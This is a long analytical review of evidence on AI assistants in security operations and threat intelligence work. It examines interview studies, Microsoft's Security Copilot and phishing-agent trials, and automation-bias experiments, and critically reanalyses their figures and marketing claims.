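Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted models to lean towards false alarms, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never see an attack that the model fails to flag. This makes sense for a single alert, but over a year it gives analysts more alerts to read, and the interviewees named fatigue and time pressure as causes of over-reliance.

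Analysts disagreed about automatic action. One argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automation was too dangerous. Both could be right about different actions, as it is much easier to unlock one clerk's account than to undo the shutdown of a critical server. In attribution, the equivalent of a false alarm is blaming the wrong group, which can have serious consequences. A cautious model would have to answer "unknown" more often.

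**Missing local context** was a frequent complaint. One SOC manager's model kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as possible data theft, when they were the company's scheduled backups. About half of the interviewees blamed false output on this kind of gap, and some blamed SOCs that couldn't give the model the right data. An information security officer at a bank complained that there were too many data sources and that the model had access to only some of them.

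More context would presumably have fixed the backup problem, but it would help less when a model invents a vendor report. Thurner and colleagues warn that their interviewees, who are security experts, may misjudge why language models fail. A team that blames every mistake on missing data may keep connecting new sources when it should be checking the answers.

Worries about confidentiality have little effect on what people use. All but one of the 25 interviewees distrusted the companies that provide language models, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOC. Almost all agreed that running models on their own servers would solve the problem, but only seven had done so.

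Bans don't always work. One head of security said employees forward data to their private email to paste it into ChatGPT. Karaosman and colleagues also describe financial staff using public chatbots for quick threat intelligence tasks despite restrictions, and recommend giving them an approved route that removes sensitive details and keeps a log. That seems more promising than another ban, because people who use a chatbot against the rules are unlikely to ask a colleague to check its answers.

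In CTI, a query can itself reveal sensitive information. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found several that described cloud models as an unacceptable risk for sensitive intelligence work, because every query passes through a third party's systems. If the freight company's analyst asks a cloud chatbot about the attacker's server, the provider receives a record of what she is investigating, even if she leaves out the company's name.

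Accountability matters most to the banks. An information security officer told Karaosman and colleagues that if the bank can't explain how a system reached its conclusion, the auditors "will not accept it". Another interviewee complained that nobody tells users when a model was last retrained or how its performance is measured. In Thurner and colleagues' study, a head of security asked whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake, and expected that customers hit by ransomware would want someone held responsible.

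Many of the SOC interviewees wanted the model's answers to come with reasoning and sources so that they could verify them. One engineer pointed out that a language model can produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers, and an analyst warned that its citations aren't always reliable. An auditor who asks only for an explanation could therefore get a fluent one for a bad decision. Asking for the evidence the analyst opened, the model version, and a note of what the analyst changed would be safer.

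Analysts can also be given too much explanation. *Too Much to Trust* (2025), which surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24, starts from the idea that the right amount depends on the analyst's role, the alert and how much else she has to think about. A SOC analyst with 50 alerts waiting may ignore a page of reasoning that a CTI analyst would read closely.

### Do juniors lose skills or gain them?

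Many people in these studies worry about how assistants will affect junior staff. Some expect experienced analysts to lose skills through lack of practice. Others fear that new analysts will never learn those skills, which would be harder to fix because they would have nothing to refresh.

ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports that AI tools increasingly perform or speed up tasks such as alert triage, log analysis and report writing, and that junior staff have traditionally done many such tasks. According to Nath and colleagues, companies need experienced analysts to supervise the models, but analysts get that experience from the tasks the models are taking over. An analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" and predicted a generation of SOC staff who couldn't work without language models.

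In 28 Reddit posts, users argued that if the tools replace any SOC role, it will be the most junior one. One user described a company that had let all eight of its junior SOC staff go. According to the post, ordinary scripted automation was already doing almost everything, and the AI tool took over only the last manual task, reviewing phishing emails. Junior jobs were disappearing before language models arrived, and it is hard to tell how much faster they are disappearing now.

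Some practitioners also use assistants for teaching and learning. A head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees described an assistant that trains new staff, especially at an office in India with high staff turnover. It searches the company's own material, writes exercises for different skill levels and tests people for badges. "Onboarding is now much faster," the interviewee said. On Reddit, 20 posts described using language models to understand something new, such as an obscure command or a vague error message, and one trainer has ChatGPT write practice incidents for juniors.

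These are good uses, but faster onboarding doesn't necessarily produce better analysts. New staff may only start closing tickets sooner, with the assistant's help. An engineer in the same study liked that juniors take their questions to the tool instead of to senior colleagues, who then have time for more important things. The juniors may get quicker answers, but they miss a conversation in which an experienced colleague might notice that they are asking the wrong question.

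Some survey evidence suggests that experience helps people use the tools well. *Security for AI is creating an expertise paradox*, a text from the 451 Alliance, reports that about 72% of respondents said senior staff benefit most from AI, because they recognise false output and can correct it, while 28% said juniors do. These shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer that both benefit equally. Juniors may also still benefit a lot. The same text cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which programmers who relied heavily on AI did significantly worse when they later had to explain the code. Unlike an opinion survey, this research tested what people learned, but it studied programmers rather than threat intelligence analysts.

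How much a junior learns probably depends largely on how she uses the assistant. Suppose a new analyst at the freight company has to separate the attacker's addresses from the company's own. If she makes her own list first and then asks the assistant what she got wrong, she practises that judgement and gets a correction, which she wouldn't do by copying the assistant's list into the report. The company could find out which is happening by testing her on a case without the assistant every few months. None of these interview or forum studies includes such a test, so both sides of the dispute are still offering plausible opinions.

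CTI may be more exposed than the SOC because most formal CTI teams are very small. If a team's only experienced analyst leaves, there may be nobody left who has done the work by hand.

### What people can't report about themselves

The people in these studies are not typical. Thurner and colleagues advertised their study as one about language models, turned away three people who had never used them, and found ten of the 25 participants through their own contacts. Karaosman and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in AI were more likely to answer. Reddit users also tend to follow new technology more closely than other practitioners, and nobody can check whether a poster works in a SOC. This selection probably makes the tools look more common than they are. It could raise or lower reported trust, since enthusiasts like the tools more but have also seen them fail more often.

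Interviewees may also describe how they think they should work rather than how they do. Most of the 25 SOC practitioners stressed that people should verify output before it takes effect, but a few admitted that they didn't always do so. Nearly all recommended retrieval, but only one mentioned using it. If interviewees also check output less than they say they do, the "Check" column of the table is too optimistic.

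Even honest people may not know how much they check the model's output. One SOC manager said that because the tool works well, people skip one review, then another, until the model makes more and more of the decisions and "we are not even noticing it". If that is accurate, these people would sincerely tell an interviewer that they review everything.

It is also hard to judge whether the distrust is excessive, because nobody knows how often the tools are wrong in this kind of work. Palmieri and colleagues found more than twenty studies that named hallucination as a concern, but only one that measured the hallucination rate of a complete system for open-source intelligence, which draws on public information. The rate was 4% under favourable conditions. An analyst who rejected every answer from such a system would be wrong most of the time, but the same caution might be sensible with a tool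 that made up a third of the suspects it named.

Bias was among the risks that Thurner and colleagues' interviewees discussed least, and many dismissed it. But they were rating bias in the model, and the researchers didn't ask whether a model's suggestion had ever changed an interviewee's mind. People are also poor judges of whether a suggestion has influenced them. An analyst who had anchored on a suspect in the assistant's first answer would probably remember the days of work that followed and say she had reached the conclusion herself.

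## Trials and field comparisons of speed and accuracy

An experiment can show how an assistant changes people's work without relying on their own account of it. If researchers give the assistant to a random half of the participants, the two halves differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the assistant. Microsoft ran two such trials with Security Copilot in late 2023 and early 2024. Both tested SOC work with a version of the product that used GPT-4, and the product has changed a great deal since.

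### The Security Copilot trials

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes both trials. The first had 149 novices with ordinary IT skills but no security expertise. Microsoft recruited them on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, according to *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts* (Cambon, Hecht and colleagues, 2023). The second had 147 professionals from a staffing agency that provides security services to Microsoft and other large companies. Three-quarters of them had at least five years' experience.

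Everyone worked in a version of Defender that Microsoft had set up for the trial, and half also had Copilot. The system contained two sample attacks, a ransomware intrusion and a fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. Participants had four tasks:

1. **Script analysis:** multiple-choice questions about what the attacker's scripts did.
2. **Incident report:** multiple-choice questions about the facts of the incident.
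3. **Guided response:** multiple-choice questions about how to fix the damage.
4. **Incident summary:** a short essay on what had happened.

Each set of multiple-choice questions was worth 5 points, for a total of 15. For the essay, security experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many of them each essay contained. The table gives the effect of having Copilot. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if Copilot had no effect).

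| | Novices: score | Novices: time | Professionals: score | Professionals: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple-choice total; time for all tasks** | 35% higher | 26% less | 7% higher | 23% less |
| **Script analysis** | 34% higher | 22% less | 12% higher | 10% less* |
| **Incident report** | 25% higher | 17% less | 1% lower* | 21% less |
| **Guided response** | 43% higher | 19% less* | 1% higher* | 26% more |
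| **Incident summary** | 80% more key facts | 29% less* | 49% more key facts | 46% less |

The professionals' 7% gain is a rise from 9.07 to 9.74 points out of 15, or from about 60% of the marks to 65%. All of it seems to come from script analysis, since their scores on the other two sets of questions hardly differed. The averages for the three sets add up to a smaller gain of about 4%, from 9.64 to 10.07. Edelman and colleagues left out people who scored worse than random guessing, which could explain the mismatch if they applied that rule to each set separately.

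The white paper reports an overall speed gain of 22% in its text and 23.1% in its table. That difference is trivial, but the discrepancy for script analysis matters because the text reports a statistically significant gain of 14%, while the table gives 10.1% with p = 0.15, which is not statistically significant. Microsoft's marketing sheet *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* uses the 14% figure and omits the task on which professionals were slower.

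Both overall figures compare the Copilot group's time with the researchers' estimate of how long people without Copilot would have needed to match that group's accuracy. In an invented example, people with Copilot take 50 minutes and score 10 points, while people without it take 55 minutes and score 9. The saving before adjusting for accuracy is 9%. If each extra point goes with 10 more minutes among people without Copilot, they would need 65 minutes to score 10, and the saving becomes 23%.

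This adjustment makes sense because someone who gives up and guesses will finish early. But it assumes that a person who spent longer would improve as much as the slower people in the group did. Slower people may have done better because they are more careful, in which case ten more minutes might do little for anyone else.

Novices without Copilot finished only about 5 minutes later than those with it, partly because many of them seem to have given up. Copilot users thought it had saved them 38 minutes. They may have been estimating how long equally good work would take alone, but the gap is still a reason to distrust users' own estimates of time saved. The "up to 40 percent" savings that Microsoft reported from its preview customers may be one such estimate.

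Edelman and colleagues think professionals were slower with Copilot on guided response because it often took more than 20 seconds to open and this was by far the shortest task. That is plausible, and the professionals may also have already known what to do and spent the extra time reading advice they didn't need.

### What the summary scores leave out

Professionals with Copilot included an average of 6.95 of the 15 key facts in their essays, compared with 4.67 for those without it. This is a large improvement, but they still left out more than half of the facts the experts wanted. Microsoft nevertheless uses the result in a later sales document to argue that Copilot's summaries are more complete, "ensuring critical details were not missed".

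Participants could paste Copilot's summary into their essay, so the score partly measures Copilot's writing rather than the analyst's work. The researchers also didn't ask the grading model to look for unsupported claims. An essay with seven true facts and three invented ones would therefore get the same content score as an essay with only the seven true facts, even though in an intelligence report one of the inventions might be the attacker's name.

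Banstola and colleagues cite a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents that found that fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model could save effort and were easier to read.

The key-fact count is also a doubtful measure of skill. Without Copilot, the novices included 5.89 facts, more than the professionals did. The professionals may have written shorter essays because they are used to busy readers, or they may have made less effort. On the multiple-choice questions, novices with Copilot scored higher (9.67 points) than professionals without it (9.07). This does not show that Copilot can replace years of experience, because these were separate trials and the professionals had to work without any of their usual tools.

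### Why the novice figures changed

Microsoft has published two sets of results for the same 149 novices. Microsoft (2023) announced at its Ignite conference that people with Copilot were 44% more accurate. It described the participants as "new in career" analysts, although they were freelancers with no security expertise. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* (2023) gave the scores for separate tasks, and Cambon and colleagues published the essay results that December. The second set, in a white paper of January 2024, has different numbers for nearly everything except speed.

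| Gain for novices with Copilot | November and December 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy overall** | 44% | 35% |
| **Incident report accuracy** | 11% | 25% |
| **Guided response accuracy** | 73% | 43% |
| **Key facts in the summary** | 151% | 80% |
| **Speed overall** | 26% | 26% |

In a footnote, Edelman and colleagues say they changed their rules for cleaning the data and improved the questions they put to the grading model. They don't describe the old rules, but the new ones exclude people who scored below chance. Many people without Copilot had guessed or left questions blank, so excluding the lowest scorers would raise that group's average and shrink Copilot's advantage. That is consistent with the smaller gains in overall accuracy and guided response, but it doesn't explain why the gain for incident reports more than doubled.

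Copilot's advantage on the essays fell by almost half, although the novices hadn't written anything new. The new grading questions probably caused most of the drop. The researchers describe the results as "qualitatively and directionally unchanged", which is true because every figure still favours Copilot. But the size of the advantage matters to a buyer who used the 151% figure to work out whether the product was worth its price.

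The 35% is the better figure to quote because it replaced the 44%, but it may understate how much Copilot helped. If Copilot lifts some weak participants above chance, the new rule removes more weak people from the group without Copilot, which leaves the two groups less similar than randomisation made them.

### Incidents in working SOCs

In the trials, people spent a short time on attacks that Microsoft had prepared. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) instead uses Defender records of real incidents from March to August 2024 to compare 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 that hadn't. It measures the time between an analyst first opening an incident and someone marking it as resolved.

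To choose the comparison group, they estimated each organisation's probability of adopting Copilot from its industry, country, customer category and Microsoft licences. They then matched each adopter with the non-adopter whose probability was closest. (Two adopters had the same match.)

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, adopters' average time falls from 60 minutes to 40, while non-adopters' falls 5%, from 60 to 57. The same 5% drop would have put adopters at 57 minutes, so their actual time of 40 is 30% lower than expected. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same proportion without Copilot.

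In the first month after adoption, adopters were 3% slower than the comparison predicts (p = 0.82), and in the second they were 13% faster (p = 0.40). Neither result is distinguishable from chance. From the third month they were 30% faster, with p = 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The standard error that Bono and colleagues report implies a 95% range for this association from less than 1% to about 51%.

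The paper suggests that organisations need time to learn how to use Copilot. That seems reasonable, but organisations that adopted it in July had no third month in the data, so the later estimate covers a different mix of organisations. Testing three periods also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

The estimate held up fairly well when the researchers changed details of the method. Most versions gave savings of around 30%, though usually with p between 0.05 and 0.10, and one gave 23% with p = 0.16. Among organisations with at least 100 incidents both before and after adoption, the saving was 34% (p = 0.039). These checks make it less likely that the result is a fluke of one choice of method, but they reuse many of the same incidents, so they aren't independent confirmations.

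The main weakness is that the organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot. Bono and colleagues give the example of a SOC that buys it because its budget has grown. That SOC might also hire two analysts and send everyone on a course, so incidents would close faster even if nobody opened Copilot. Matching on industry and licences can't remove this problem. The researchers also note that organisations expecting the largest benefit are the most likely to pay, so a typical non-adopter might gain less. In a randomised trial, hiring plans and expectations can't affect who gets the tool.

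An organisation counted as an adopter even if its analysts used Copilot on only some of their incidents. The minimum to qualify was 200 uses, while adopters averaged nearly 600 incidents each over the six months. Low use would make Copilot's effect harder to detect, but also makes it less clear that Copilot caused the improvement.

The time to close an incident, like the hours saved in Microsoft's customer stories, doesn't show whether analysts closed it correctly. The main analysis also excluded incidents that took longer than 12 hours, because factors such as shift changes affect them. A serious intrusion like the one at the freight company would probably have been excluded.

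A randomised trial in working SOCs would be difficult but possible. *Generative AI in Real-World Workplaces* (Jaffe, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial Microsoft ran of its office assistant, in which more than 60 organisations let researchers randomly assign licences among their staff. Few SOCs have enough analysts to do the same. A company could instead switch the assistant on for a random half of its incidents and have someone check a sample of the closed cases.

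### Who funds and designs the studies

Microsoft sells Copilot, and its researchers designed the Copilot trials and the live comparison. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that the company funded all the work in their report and has "a commercial interest" in showing that Copilot makes people more productive. This doesn't make the results false, and the white paper includes the slower response task, the 38-minute misjudgement and the missing check for unsupported claims, even though they don't help Microsoft sell the product.

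The choice of tasks probably matters more than any dishonesty would. The trials tested script analysis, incident reporting, guided response and incident summaries, four tasks that Copilot had features for. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect smaller gains in ordinary work, where an analyst first has to figure out "what needs figuring out". Cambon and colleagues likewise write that Microsoft's early studies mostly covered tasks on the "AI-friendly side". Microsoft has also run trials with a phishing agent and with IT administrators. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that the administrators were about 35% more accurate with Copilot.

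Independent trials are hard to find. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), an academic survey, classes the Copilot trial as an unblinded vendor evaluation that nobody has independently replicated. Participants in an unblinded trial know whether they have the tool. This is almost unavoidable with a chat assistant, but it may affect how hard they try and how they rate the tool.

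The closest thing to an outside trial is a study of Dropzone AI, a product that investigates alerts. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC and incident response experience to work with or without Dropzone. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. People with Dropzone finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

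The accuracy figures are less clear. In its press release, the Alliance reports gains of 22% and 29%. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the scores were 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, or gains of only 13% and 5%. Dropzone AI describes the 22–29% as accuracy in "identifying required actions", so the Alliance may have presented one part of the scoring as overall accuracy.

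The Alliance says that Dropzone supported the project but had no influence over its content, and that its own analysts handled the data. Dropzone AI says on another page that it commissioned the study. A study that a vendor pays an outside body to run is better than one the vendor runs itself, but this one still tested the sponsor's tool, on two alerts of a kind the tool was built to investigate.

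Both groups were about equally confident in their answers, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that people weren't relying too much on the AI, but it's weak evidence. People who relied on the AI only as much as it deserved would be less confident when it was wrong, and an average over all the answers can't show whether confidence fell in those cases.

### What carries over to threat intelligence

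No participants in these studies were recruited as CTI analysts or asked to identify who was behind an attack. Script analysis is the most relevant task, because CTI analysts need to know what an attacker's code does. It is also the only multiple-choice task on which professionals became significantly more accurate. The freight company's analyst could reasonably expect help with the script in the clerk's PDF, and she could check part of the answer by running the file in a sandbox. Current models are far better than GPT-4 at reading code, so a new trial might well find a larger gain.

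The results for summaries carry over less well to threat intelligence, because a report scored by counting key facts would earn points for naming a suspect even if it gave no confidence level. The time saved may also be small relative to the whole job. If an analyst spends eight hours of a three-week investigation reading scripts and writing summaries, a 23% saving is less than two hours. Analysts spend most of the remaining time finding sources, judging whether they are independent and comparing suspects, which the trials didn't test.

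Even with Copilot, the professionals lost about a third of the multiple-choice marks. Edelman and colleagues don't report what Copilot had told them when they answered wrongly, so it is unclear from the trial whether they relied on it too little or too much. A company would need to train its analysts differently in each case.

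## Experiments in which the machine is wrong

To measure reliance, researchers need the assistant to give both right and wrong answers. If every answer is right, an analyst who accepts everything scores as well as one who checks everything first, and if every answer is wrong, an analyst who rejects everything looks like an excellent judge. Researchers also need a group that works without the assistant, because analysts miss some attacks unaided.

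A good assistant makes too few mistakes for an experiment to rely on natural ones. If it makes one mistake in every 1,000 emails, 56 analysts who read 25 emails each would see one or two mistakes between them. Researchers therefore usually plant errors so that every analyst sees some, but a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than a real one.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most useful experiment of this kind on security staff tested Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, the type of agent behind the 200 hours a month at St. Luke's. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports results from 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, who judged whether emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious were malicious. This is SOC work, and Bono doesn't identify any of the analysts as CTI analysts.

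The emails came from a random sample of 93, of which experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so the researchers had to create errors themselves. They changed the agent's verdict on malicious emails to "Not Malicious" and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, they gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a genuine one. They also created false alarms by labelling some harmless emails malicious.

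Each analyst judged 25 emails, five malicious and 20 harmless. The agent's verdict was wrong on two of them, one malicious email that it cleared and one harmless email that it flagged. The researchers randomly assigned analysts to three groups:

- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Blind** (59 analysts) saw the five flagged emails first, but no verdicts and no mention of AI.
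- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the flagged emails first, with the agent's verdict and explanation for every email.

The researchers told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Both figures were exactly true of the 25 emails, so an analyst could have calculated that one of the 20 cleared emails was probably malicious. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and their pay depended on points and speed.

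In the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but this compares two different jobs. The control group had to read everything, while for the Aware group Bono counted only the emails that the agent had flagged, because the real product closes the others itself. When about 12% of reported emails are malicious, an unaided analyst reads eight or nine to find one, but she would need to read only one if a perfect agent had removed the harmless emails. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to closing the cleared emails and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

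The gain of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as in the sample of 93. That sample had only 11 malicious emails, and an agent that catches 76% of malicious emails in the long run would still catch all 11 about one time in 20. According to Bono, Microsoft's own measurements on large samples are close to 80%. The gain in speed is still large with an agent that accurate, but it falls to 5.0, and to 3.1 if a fifth of reported emails are malicious.

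They don't measure protection, however. Bono calculates the Aware group's rate as

true positives per minute = (π × α) / T

where π is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, α is the share of those that the analyst confirms, and T is the average time per flagged email. The formula leaves out the agent's recall, the share of all malicious emails that it flags. An agent could clear nine out of ten attacks and still get the same productivity score, as long as its few flags were equally accurate.

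In Microsoft's launch announcement (*Microsoft Ignite 2025*), Pinkston (2025) shortened the result to "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", omitting "per analyst minute". The shortened claim can't be right, because the control group already found 79% of the malicious emails, so nobody could find more than about 1.3 times as many. With a perfect agent, the Aware group found 88%.

### What analysts did with the wrong verdicts

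The product closes emails it clears, but analysts in the Aware group judged all 25, so the trial can show how they responded to both kinds of mistake. Because the control group never saw a verdict, its column shows how often people reach the same answer on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious, correct** | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
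| **Malicious, wrong** | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| **Not malicious, correct** | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| **Not malicious, wrong** | Not malicious | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

In the bottom row, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. Each analyst had one such email, so about 26 of 56 people missed theirs, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. The extra misses are errors of omission. The groups are small, but the difference of 29 percentage points (95% range roughly 12 to 46) is very unlikely to be due to chance.

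The evidence on errors of commission is much weaker. The Aware group accepted the planted false alarm slightly more often than the control group called the same kind of email malicious, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Bono writes in the abstract that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts", which fairly summarizes that result. But in the discussion he drops the word "malicious" and writes that they don't simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts, a broader claim that the figures in the bottom row don't support.

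Even the narrower claim is uncertain. More than half of the Aware group accepted the false alarm, and the 95% range for the difference from the control group runs from about 13 points lower to 25 points higher. The trial did not detect a rise in acceptance, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one.

Agreeing with the agent's clearances was reasonable. If an analyst can't decide about a cleared email, which has a 5% chance of being malicious, she would earn 0.2 points on average by calling it malicious and 0.95 by calling it harmless. Under these rules she should accept the clearance unless something in the email raises the chance above 20%. The Aware group scored about 18.5 points per person on the 20 cleared emails, against 15.7 for the control group, because it raised far fewer false alarms.

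The verdicts seem to have changed how willing analysts were to call an email malicious more than how well they could tell malicious emails from harmless ones. A standard measure of that ability, d′, is 0 for someone who guesses. Calculated from the rounded percentages for cleared emails, it is about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the Aware group. The Aware group avoided about 14 false alarms for every extra attack it missed. That is a good trade under Microsoft's scoring, in which an attack counts as much as four harmless emails, but a bad one for a company that would rather investigate 20 false alarms than miss one attack.

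Part of the difference may also come from the order of the emails. The wrongly cleared email could appear anywhere in the control group's queue, but in the Aware group's queue it always came after the five flagged emails, when analysts may have been tired or expecting only harmless ones. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results would help to separate these explanations, but the paper's table of behaviour leaves that group out.

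### The case for closing emails unseen

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't see emails the agent has cleared. He argues that they mostly agree with the agent's clearances, so having them check takes a lot of time and adds "minimal" protection. Microsoft's manual says the product already works this way. The agent classifies alerts it judges harmless as false positives and resolves them, while malicious ones stay open for an analyst.

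The trial's figures allow a test of this argument. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which about 119 are malicious (the paper's rate is 11.88%). An agent with 80% recall and 80% precision flags 95 of them, along with 24 harmless emails. It clears the other 881, about 24 of which are malicious. The table shows what would happen to the cleared emails if analysts behaved as they did in the trial.

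| What happens to the 881 cleared emails | Attacks caught, of 24 | False alarms | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent closes them unseen** | 0 | 0 | None |
| **Analysts see the agent's verdicts** | 13 | 120 | 27 hours |
| **Analysts judge them unaided** | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

(The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge an email in two seconds. The table assumes minutes.)

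Catching 13 of 24 attacks is more than minimal protection, but unaided analysts would catch 20. The trial therefore suggests that people find fewer of the agent's mistakes when they can see its verdict, and it gives little reason to think that they can't find them. Bono's argument depends on comparing closure without review only with review in which analysts can see the verdict.

The argument about time is much stronger. Analysts would find an attack about every four minutes by reading the flagged emails, but about every two hours by reading the cleared ones with verdicts. Reading the cleared emails without verdicts takes slightly less time per attack but produces 300 false alarms, which somebody then has to deal with. The true time per attack is probably longer still, since analysts may become less watchful when only one email in 37 is malicious. A SOC that can't keep up with its flagged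 emails would be right to read those first.

But it may be worth spending two hours to catch an attack. The theft at the freight company began with one email. Most phishing emails don't lead to a theft of that size, though, and somebody has already been suspicious enough to report each of these. Whether the time is well spent depends on how many colleagues received the same email and what an intruder could reach through their accounts, neither of which the trial measured.

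Bono also reports that letting an agent close emails unseen made no statistically significant difference to the share of attacks caught, even when the agent had 80% recall. The raw figures are 70% with the agent and 79% without. After he adjusts for analysts' experience, the gap is 4 points (p = 0.497), which implies a 95% range from roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better. That range is too wide to show that the share stayed within about 3 points of manual work, which was one of his research questions.

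A better agent would make the case for closure much stronger. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that redesigning a system for sorting security alerts cut the share of attacks it missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. Those results come from public datasets of alerts, so they may not carry over to phishing. If they did, the agent would wrongly clear about 48 of the 119 malicious emails before the redesign and about four after it. Analysts who saw the verdicts would catch about two of those four in 27 hours of reading. But a company that never looks at cleared emails has no good way to learn whether its agent misses many attacks or few.

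Microsoft has since extended the agent, in preview, to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, including alerts about possible web shells, which let an intruder control a server remotely. The manual mentions the product's "controlled evaluations", but Bono's trial covered only emails. An undetected intruder on a server could do more damage than a missed phishing email, so the trade-off between saving time and missing attacks may be different.

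When the agent closes alerts that no person has seen, it also affects CTI analysts, even if they never use it. Suppose three employees at the freight company report versions of the same email, and the agent wrongly clears two of them. The CTI analyst, who wants to know whether the attacker targeted the clerk specifically, finds one malicious report instead of three.

### What makes people accept an error

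The phishing agent's explanations had the same assured tone whether its verdicts were right or wrong. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which the tone varied. They asked 34 people with mixed backgrounds to judge six emails, and 24 people with a background in computer science, none of them professional security analysts, to judge four samples of network traffic. Participants judged half of the cases alone and half with a language model, Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic.

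The researchers didn't have to plant errors, because these older models made enough of their own. For emails, 9% of the answers were wrong and 12% inconclusive, and for traffic, 13% were wrong and 31% inconclusive. People still did better with the model than without it. In the traffic task, the share of attacks they caught rose from 59% to 75%, though practice may explain some of the gain, because everyone did that task without the model first.

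About half of the model's answers about emails were definite, such as "This is a phishing email". People were more likely to follow definite answers (β = 1.57, p = 0.026), which in a logistic regression corresponds to almost five times the odds of following the advice. The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, so the model may have given definite answers more often for easy emails, where people would have agreed with it anyway.

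In eight cases, people gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. In 28 cases, people corrected a mistake after right advice, and in 14 they ignored right advice and stayed wrong. People therefore ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, but they also had many more chances to ignore good advice because the model was usually right.

This study provides little direct evidence about professional CTI analysts, but the effect of wording could well matter to them. A model may write "this is Mustang Panda" or "this could be Mustang Panda" from the same evidence, and an analyst who treats the definite sentence as stronger evidence would then be responding to the model's style.

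*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an annotation experiment with 2,784 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it as evidence of automation bias, but the experiment also tested several other influences. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

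Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did, presumably to save effort, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. An analyst who has to write a justification every time she disagrees with an assistant might also accept more of its suggestions, both right and wrong.

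People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but only for the 1,230 participants who had completed a separate survey. This result depends on how often the suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 20%. On the seven scored tables, the sceptic would get 70% right and the enthusiast 69%. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the sceptic would still get 70%, but the enthusiast would get 76%. The experiment is therefore a reason for a CTI team to want more sceptics only if its assistant is often wrong.

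A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which is surprising if people form a lasting view of a tool early. Three examples may be too few to form one, or participants may have judged each table separately.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. In CTI, a wrongly copied file hash resembles the swapped digits, since an analyst can compare it with the source. If an assistant attributes an attack to one group because of malware that several groups share, the details it cites may all be correct, and the analyst has to know about the other groups to see the mistake.

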